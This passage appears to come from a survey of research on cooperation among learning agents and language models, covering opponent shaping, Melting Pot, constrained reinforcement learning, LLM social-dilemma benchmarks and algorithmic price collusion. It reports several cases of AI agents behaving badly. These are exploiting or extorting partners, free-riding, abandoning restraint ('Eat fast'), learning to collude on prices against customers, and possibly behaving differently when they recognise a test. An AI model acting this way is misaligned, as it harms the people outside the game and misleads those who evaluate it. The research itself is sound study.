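The last term is the product of how much agent 1 gains from a change in its partner's policy and how much agent 1 can alter the partner's next step by changing its own policy.

The sellers can illustrate this if A can react to B's last price. Suppose B charges the high price with probability q each week. A charges the high price with probability m if B charged it the week before, and otherwise charges the low price. Over many weeks, A averages 1 + 4q − mq − mq² and B averages 1 − q + 4mq − mq². Both m and q start at 0.5.

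1. Raising m lowers A's payoff at a rate of 0.75, so an ordinary learner would make m smaller. With q at 0.5, B would start cutting its own price once m fell below a third.
2. Raising q increases A's payoff at a rate of 3.
3. Raising m increases B's incentive to raise q, also at a rate of 3.
4. The LOLA term is therefore 3 × 3 × η = 9η. If η is greater than about 0.083, this outweighs the loss of 0.75, and A learns to reward B's high prices.

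Foerster and colleagues tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, 81.0 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 points per round. Ordinary learners played tit-for-tat 20.8 per cent of the time and averaged −1.98. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which an agent earns a point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses two if the coin is the partner's colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour.

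LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that this can make learning fail, and develops a stable version of LOLA that restores a term Foerster and colleagues had dropped.

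*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption. The team trained agents that could remember a whole game of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with both learning algorithms the team tried. When the team removed the fixed-strategy partners, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents ended up defecting.

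Weis and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why training against varied partners led agents to cooperate. This training taught agents to work out a partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Adapting in this way made them open to extortion, in which a player gives its partner just enough reason to keep cooperating while taking the larger share. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive agent learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

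The explanation is well supported within this game, since the experiments isolate each step, but the networks were small and the game had only two moves. The agents also become cooperative by learning to extort. This turned out well when both agents had that skill, but an agent with it could exploit a partner that merely adapts. A joint score would not reveal this risk.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found both outcomes with language models. They trained two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, on repeated games. One copy, the shaper, updated its policy only after five games of 20 rounds, so it could learn how its behaviour affected a partner that updated after every game.

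| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. The shaper led its partner to the stag, and both gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely. The combined payoff still rose from 2.00 to 4.06, so a researcher who looked only at that total would see an improvement. The shaper used the same method in both games, so the difference came from the payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's reward to make mutual cooperation its best outcome, its partner's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rose to 2.86.

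This kind of exploitation works only on a partner that keeps training on its games with the shaper. A model with fixed weights would not be vulnerable to it, though it might still adapt within a conversation, as Weis and colleagues' agents adapted within a game.

### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may fail to cooperate with other agents. Suppose two agents score a point whenever they choose the same colour from a list of five. A pair that trains together settles on a colour and always scores. If separate pairs settle on colours at random, agents from different pairs will match only a fifth of the time.

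Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is one of two games that became standard tests of this problem before 2025. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints. Agents that train together can invent private meanings for the hints, which mislead a stranger. To address this, Hu and co-workers proposed other-play in 2020, which shuffles interchangeable labels, such as colours, between partners during training. Agents then learn to avoid conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice. For example, suppose two strangers must pick the same colour out of five, and one colour scores 0.9 while the others score 1. They would do best to pick the lower-scoring colour, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others without prior agreement.

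The other test uses simplified versions of the video game Overcooked, in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. In 2019, Carroll and co-workers found that agents trained with copies of themselves worked poorly with human partners. Timing and movement matter as well as conventions, because two cooks can agree on the recipe and still block each other.

DeepMind's Melting Pot, the broadest benchmark of this kind, extends the test to social dilemmas. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes how each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is a physical world with its map, objects and rules, and the agents under test, called focal agents, may train in it without limit. The background population consists of other trained agents that the focal agents never meet until the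 test. In some scenarios the focal agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers, while in others they are visitors who must fit in with the background population's conventions.

The main score is the average return per focal agent, where return means total reward over an episode. In the invented example below, each of two groups of three focal agents plays with the same two background players.

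| | Returns of focal agents | Returns of background players | Melting Pot score | Total for all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group X | 8, 6, 4 | 1, 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Group Y | 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 5 | 27 |

Group X wins although it leaves the background players much worse off. Leibo and colleagues anticipated this and suggest also reporting the background players' average return as a sign of how agents might affect people. They connect this measure to AI safety. However, it is a secondary measure and covers only outsiders who are players in the game, so it excludes the sellers' buyers.

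Researchers usually rescale published scores so that an agent acting at random gets about 0 and one trained directly on the test gets about 1. If those two agents earned 2 and 10 in the example, group X would score (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. Rescaled scores can be misleading, however. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reports that every method seemed to do well in its version of the Coin Game, although none had learned to cooperate. Random play scored so badly that anything else looked good by comparison.

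Leibo and colleagues also trained prosocial agents, which shared their rewards. These agents tended to raise the returns of the background players but scored lower on average than selfish agents. In some worlds they had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar defectors exploited them. But in Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. These results suggest that agents need to decide whether to cooperate based on whom they meet.

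The second version of the benchmark has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In one of its cooking tests, random agents beat all the trained ones because they stayed out of the way of the competent cooks already in the kitchen. The trained agents were networks that learned from scratch with only pixels as input, so their low scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends the test with unfamiliar partners to language-model agents.

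### Language models in the same worlds

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent language models in new versions of two Melting Pot worlds, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, eaten apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby. The models had no training in these worlds. Each agent had to discover hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools clean which kind of waste, and could keep notes from one trial to the next. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials on the same map and could not talk to each other.

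The agents learned many of the rules, and almost every model did better in the second trial of Clean Up than in the first. Cooperation then weakened. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning by its effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the agents' shares. It is 5 when five agents share the work equally, and about 1.5 when one agent does 80 per cent and the other four do 5 per cent each. The effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for nearly every model. Some agents noted that they could rely on the others to clean while they harvested.

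Every team in the harvest world eventually ate its last apple. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in both worlds, kept the orchard alive much longer than the other models did. From the third trial, however, its agents concluded that restraint would not benefit them because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples anyway.

Guo and colleagues then formed a mixed team with one agent from each of five models. In Clean Up, where one agent can clean the river for everyone, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The river stayed productive, and the team gathered more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the harvest world, where the orchard survives only if nearly every agent holds back, the Claude agent's restraint was not enough to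 save it. The agent gave up, writing, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

The experiment used only three random configurations of each world, so small differences between models mean little. The overall pattern is clearer and supports two findings from the earlier work. Free-riding persists in models far more capable than the networks of 2017, and a model's success with copies of itself is still a weak predictor of its success with unfamiliar agents. The tendency of ordinary learners to defect has also held up, since Garcia Segura and colleagues and Weis and colleagues both reproduced it in their comparison runs. LOLA's explicit formula for a partner's learning has held up less well, because training with varied partners can achieve the same result.

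### Rewards under a cost limit

Safety researchers who train groups of agents usually start from a different formula. In constrained, or safe, multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents receive costs as well as rewards, and the task is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d a limit that the designer chooses. The details vary. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), for instance, the agents share one reward but each has its own costs and limits. For agents with competing goals, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its reward without breaking its constraints. The survey also names the main benchmarks, which are Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Safe MARobosuite and Safe MA-IsaacGym.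 All three simulate robots under limits on such things as collisions or the force in a joint.

A common method penalises cost with an adjustable weight β. The agents learn to maximise J_R − β(J_C − d), while the training program raises β when the cost J_C is above the limit d and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) compared three constrained methods on a simulated two-legged robot controlled by two agents, each moving three joints. The robot earned reward on its task and incurred cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit. After a million steps, with d set at 25, the results were as follows.

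| Method | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACPO | 207 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 |
| CA-MAMBA (their own method) | 2,527 | 16.6 |

All three methods met the limit. The two older ones had almost perfect safety scores because, as Shmueli and Shperberg explain, their policies had not yet learned to move. A robot that stands still cannot break a speed limit, so a cost score means little without the reward score.

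The same problem can arise when safety is given too much weight. In a simulated StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers, Shmueli and Shperberg set a limit of zero casualties and tested several fixed values of β. With β at 0, the team's average cost was 5.28 and it won 63 per cent of battles. With β at 1, the cost fell to 1.75 and the team won 97 per cent. With β at 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. Their cost was 8, the maximum, because the designers also counted surviving soldiers if any enemies remained; a count of deaths alone might have made the same agents look safe.

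A limit on expected cost also permits occasional episodes with very high costs. For example, nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 200 average 20, which is under a limit of 25. Agents that meet the limit at the end of training may also have exceeded it earlier. On a simulated four-legged robot, CA-MAMBA's average cost reached 83 at one checkpoint before finishing at 17.4. Costs that high during training could mean serious harm if the robot were real.

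CA-MAMBA reduces the need for real trials by letting agents practise in a learned model of their world. This model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in two of the main tasks. The method therefore sets β from measured costs instead of the model's estimates. After 100,000 steps in the StarCraft battles, it still met only 5 of 12 nonzero casualty limits, and none of the three methods met a limit of zero.

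Most of these costs concern the agents' own bodies or teammates, but a designer could also count harm to outsiders as a cost. In the sellers' game, the buyers lose 6 in each week that both prices are high. If the sellers always set the same price, limiting the buyers' average loss to 3 per week would allow high prices in at most half the weeks. The designer would still have to define the loss carefully. If it counted only overcharging, the sellers could meet the limit by selling nothing, and the buyers would lose all of the 10 that they gain from low prices.

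## Experiments with language models in social dilemmas

Researchers can describe a game to a language model in words, so the model can play it without being trained on it. One prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same payoffs as the two sellers' game. The model is instructed to maximise its total payoff over ten rounds and sees the history of play before each choice. Because the number of rounds is known, standard theory predicts defection in every round.

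Other experiments replace the payoff table with a story or a shared resource, add more players, or let the players talk to each other. Researchers measure the joint payoff, whether the resource survives, or how fair the division is. The models' weights stay fixed, so the results show how existing models behave under particular instructions, whereas the experiments in simulated worlds mostly showed what agents learn from rewards.

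### Taking from a common stock and paying into one

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. A run lasts 12 months.

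The agents can take half the stock each month without shrinking it. If each catches 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If each catches 12, the stock grows back only to 80, then to 40, and in the third month there are too few fish for everyone to take 12. Agents that empty the lake at once get 20 tons each, while agents that each catch 10 tons a month can get 120 each over the year.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two settings with the same mathematics, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. They ran each model five times per setting. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Many smaller models used up the resource in the first month. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents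 after three months, the share of runs in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run, however, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Sustainability improved significantly when the team prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, a form of moral reasoning called universalisation. However, the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also includes the largest catch the resource can sustain, so some of the improvement may come from the models not having to calculate that limit. The 2024 models are long out of date, but researchers still use the simulation, for instance in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

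Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied the reverse problem, in which agents pay into a common fund. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. In a group of N agents, one that contributes c earns

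20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions)/N.

With all seven agents in one group, each token an agent contributes produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only about 0.23 to that agent. Each agent therefore gains by free-riding, which means keeping its own tokens while sharing in what the others' contributions produce.

Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members received another 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The team compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

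| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
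| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. One o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The contrast between Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini largely persisted when the researchers changed the game's numbers and presented it as a story.

It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the difference. The two types of model also differ in how their developers trained them, and the average contribution of o3-mini rose with the amount of reasoning. That rise is weak evidence, though, because the results for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview, while the others come from five runs each.

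The best models matched people's results by different means. In the 2006 experiment that the study adapts, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence, which could matter if a group contains a determined free-rider.

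### A contest among strangers

Agents in both experiments mostly met copies of themselves. The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference tested agents with unfamiliar partners, as Melting Pot does. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a game master turns the actions that agents describe into events. The contest had five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show built from small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

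*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code and instructions around it. The organisers scored the agents on new scenarios with partners that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

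Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade, negotiate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The scores are a poor guide to what language models can do in general. Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant text, and several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to those.

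### Reputation, mediators and contracts

A designer can change the rules so that agents benefit from cooperating, instead of improving the agents themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several such rules across four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game, and a pricing game called the traveller's dilemma. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points.

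Without any added rule, all the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The team then tried the following rules, which the sellers' game can illustrate:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
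- Mediation: each player may let a mediator with a published plan choose for it. The plan might be to charge the high price if both sellers delegate and the low price if only one does. If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating and at most 1 otherwise.
- Contracts: players agree on binding payments. If a seller that undercuts alone must pay the other 3, undercutting a high price earns 2 instead of 5. Keeping the high price earns 3 whatever the other seller does.

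The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | All models equally common | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
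| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

"Selection" here is a calculation in which models that earn more than average become more common over 1,000 steps, as they might if users switched to better agents. Selection removes the cooperators when there is no rule, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removes the models that handle the rule badly, and cooperation becomes almost universal. The calculation only changes how common each of six existing models is, so it can't produce a new agent built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

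They also prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can each sustain full cooperation among rational players. Where a rule involves further rounds, the chance of another round must be high enough. The models came much closer to full cooperation under some rules than under others. Reputation worked especially poorly. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

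The team ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages over more than 50,000 decisions are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. Unlike repetition, contracts and mediators also need somebody to enforce them in practice.

### Catastrophes as two-player games

GT-HarmBench joins the two research programmes by applying the games of cooperation research to a catalogue of AI risks. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, describe how they built it:

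1. GPT-5.1 read 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, and judged that 604 involved several parties whose choices affect one another.
2. It matched each of these to one or more of six games, which gave 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game.
3. For each pair it wrote a story from each player's point of view, with numerical payoffs that the standard test leaves out.
4. It graded the stories for realism and for fit with the game, and the team kept 1,535.

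In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. In others, psychiatrists decide whether to rush patients' consent to a drug trial, and AI companies decide whether to delay a release to finish safety work. The collection has 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts, and 379 games of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but the worst outcome comes if neither does. It also has 180 coordination games, in which the players only need to make matching choices, and 141 "battles of the sexes", in which they want to match but prefer different options. The remaining 28 games have no conflict and serve as a check.

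The model reads each player's story separately and recommends an action for that player. Cobben and colleagues then combine the two recommendations and count a success if the resulting total payoff is the highest possible. Random choices would succeed in a quarter of the prisoner's dilemmas. On average, the 15 models succeeded in 61 per cent of all scenarios. The table gives success rates for some of them, in per cent.

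| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 72 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 31 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 | 35 |
| Average of all 15 | 47 | 77 | 57 | 61 |

The differences between models are too large to be noise. When the team repeated part of the test five times with 13 of the models, a model's overall score typically varied by less than 2 points. Pairs of different models did worse than pairs of copies, scoring 57 per cent against 63 per cent when only readable answers were counted. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 21 points lower with other models than with copies of itself, mostly because the other models defected in prisoner's dilemmas where it cooperated.

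Cobben and colleagues then tried five interventions on six models by adding a few sentences to each story. These described a message from the other party, a contract binding the other party, a contract with penalties, an offer of payment, or advice from a mediator. Without an intervention, the average success rate was 62 per cent. All five interventions raised it, with the smallest gain from the binding contract (3 percentage points) and the largest from the mediator (31).

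The mediator's success mainly shows that models follow good advice, because the added text told the model that a respected mediator recommended the socially best action. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the mediator's plan changed what each choice would earn, and the models had to work out whether to delegate.

Game theory would predict the contract's weakness. The model was told that the other player had committed to cooperate, but the model itself was free to defect. Defecting is still more profitable in a prisoner's dilemma, and in Chicken, a player who knows that the other will swerve does best to drive straight on. Contracts therefore raised the overall average score but also made crashes, the most dangerous outcome in Chicken, more common, because both players were told the same thing about each other. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of Chicken games to 38 per cent with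 contracts and 26 per cent with messages.

### Are more capable models more cooperative?

Studies differ on whether more capable models cooperate more. Only the larger models preserved the resource in GovSim, but the reasoning models contributed less in the public-goods game. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in groups of ten agents, on a task where models lost nothing by helping others. It found almost no correlation between cooperation and general capability (r = 0.16). OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

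GT-HarmBench shows no steady trend with model generation or size either. GPT-4o outscored the newer GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash outscored Gemini 3 Pro, but Claude Opus 4.5 outscored the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's provider may matter more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models played competitive games similarly but differed 48-fold in how much they cooperated. The provider explained more of that variation than size, reasoning ability or generation did.

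Earlier work found models rather generous. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these by being nice (they avoided defecting first), provocable (they retaliated when a partner defected) and generous (they forgave).

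Much of the disagreement probably arises because cooperation is difficult for different reasons in different games. In GovSim, the agents themselves lose if the stock collapses, and weaker models seemed unable to predict this, so more capability helped. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more, and a capable model told to maximise its points will identify this. If a new rule makes cooperation earn more, capability helps again. GPT-4o was the most cooperative player in Tewolde and colleagues' games without added rules, but under mediation it scored only 0.24, against 0.76 to 0.87 for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the two versions of Gemini.

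This fits the earlier finding that larger networks learned to defect more in one simulated world and to cooperate more in another. It doesn't explain o3's failure on a task where helping was free. The newest models in CoopEval and GT-HarmBench date from late 2025, so neither benchmark settles how today's strongest models behave. The more recent Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results in the simulated orchards.

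### How far to trust the scores

The most serious doubt about these experiments is that a game's wording can change the result completely. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to their stories, the success rate in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken fell by 10.6 points on average. When they removed the stories and left only payoffs and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98 per cent to zero. This helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually cooperated in GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas and defected in CoopEval's.

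Neither result is right for every use. Tewolde and colleagues argue that a game is a dilemma only if the points capture everything the player cares about, and that designers can't rely on every user to deploy a well-meaning agent. An agent told to maximise a shop's profit may be in much the same position as the players in their games. A model advising a defence minister is given a situation in words, as in GT-HarmBench. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and may not hold for other uses.

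Smaller changes matter too:

- Order: shuffling the options in GT-HarmBench's coordination games lowered success by 10.5 points on average, because models had often matched by picking whichever option came first.
- Memory: in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in both cases.
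- Partner: *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them. In a public-goods game, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60 per cent, while Claude did not cooperate at all.

People are also sensitive to wording. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which cooperation rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name was community-oriented or market-oriented. Researchers can address this by varying the wording and reporting the spread of results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this with three descriptions of one payoff table and several formats for the history of play.

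A model may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma, which is common in textbooks and research papers, and so can repeat a standard answer without weighing the situation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses disguising the game as a choice between yellow and blue. GT-HarmBench's stories avoid the vocabulary of game theory, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still identified the type of game more than 95 per cent of the time when asked. The small Llama 3.2 3B did so only 11 per cent of the time, yet it reached mutual cooperation in 77 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Some of its cooperation may result from a failure to notice that defecting would bring a higher payoff.

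For a model, recognising a game is different from behaving better because it realises it is being tested. To look for the latter, Cobben and colleagues had another model read 2,666 records of reasoning from ten models, and it flagged 0.34 per cent of them. That is reassuring, but only summaries of the reasoning were available for five of the ten models, and a model can notice a test without writing it down.

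Cobben and colleagues defend their simple games by arguing that a failure in such a clean setting is informative. They accept that two-player games with a single choice leave out reputation, private information and unequal power, and that recommending an action is different from taking it. To answer the objection that GPT-5.1 invented the payoffs, they redrew the numbers at random while keeping each player's order of preference. The ranking of the models hardly changed, although the scores for Chicken did.

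None of this addresses who loses when players cooperate. GT-HarmBench adds up only the two players' payoffs. In most of its published examples, the cooperative choice also protects patients, voters or the public, so a high score may reflect reluctance to harm bystanders more than willingness to work with a rival. Outsiders' interests conflict in one example, where two dominant AI companies can agree to slow the automation of jobs, or one can automate fully and undercut the other's prices. Slowing automation protects workers, but it also spares the companies a price war that would have benefited their customers.

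The other experiments also leave out harm to outsiders. In GovSim's river scenario, five factories that cooperate perfectly still pollute half the water every month, and the scores don't count the harm to anyone downstream. In the Concordia contest, a successful strike counts as cooperation even though it harms the boss. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their rules could support collusion, and the contract that kept both sellers' prices high would do so. None of the scoring rules gives an agent credit for refusing to cooperate in order to protect outsiders.

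## Pricing and market experiments in which cooperation is the failure

Economists have turned the sellers' game into a simulated market with customers. Most of their experiments use Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices at the same time and customers then decide where to buy. If the products are identical, the cheapest firm gets every customer, so rivals undercut one another until the price falls to cost. In the standard experimental market, the products differ slightly, so a firm that charges more than its rivals keeps some customers and the competitive price stays above cost.

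Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the version that many later studies copy. Two firms each pay 1 to make a unit. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

where exp is the exponential function and the final 1 represents the option of buying from neither firm. The Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these results:

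| Prices | Profit of each firm | Customers who buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both 1.47 | 22, 22 | 94 |
| Both 1.92 | 34, 34 | 73 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41, 20 | 84 |

The firms face a social dilemma because each gains by cutting its price alone. If they cooperate successfully, 21 customers go without and the rest pay more.

The usual collusion index compares the firms' profit with these two benchmarks:

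(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If firms earn 18 where competition would give them 10 and monopoly 20, the index is (18 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.8, meaning they have captured 80 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could make. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled payoffs in the same way to measure cooperation, but a score of 0.8 that would be a success in their experiments is a failure here. The index alone doesn't show whether cooperation is desirable or how much customers lose.

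### Simple learners and the forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning from 1989 that is far simpler than today's agents. It works as follows:

1. Each firm's algorithm keeps a table of estimated future profits. There are 15 possible prices, so the table has 225 rows, one for each pair of prices that the firms could have charged in the last period, and 15 columns for the price to charge next.
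2. In each period the algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row. Sometimes it picks at random, and it does so less and less often as training goes on.
3. It then adjusts the estimate Q for the price it chose. If π is the profit it earned and Q′ the best estimate in the next row, the new value is (1 − α)Q + α(π + δQ′). Here α is the speed of learning and δ the discount factor.

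Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they could not communicate. After training, the index was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination of learning speed and exploration tested. In a typical setting, it averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

Algorithms may charge high prices because they have learned to cooperate, or simply because they have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, both prices stayed low for a few periods, and most pairs were back at the old price after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically 3 to 4 per cent of the cheater's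 discounted profits. This temporary punishment looks like a forgiving version of grim trigger, the permanent punishment that sustains high prices in the simplest folk-theorem arguments.

The index also fell as the algorithms became less patient, much as theory predicts. In this market, grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices only if δ, which measures patience, is above about 0.4. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the index from over 0.8 to 0.16. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also priced almost competitively.

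### Punishment or unfinished learning

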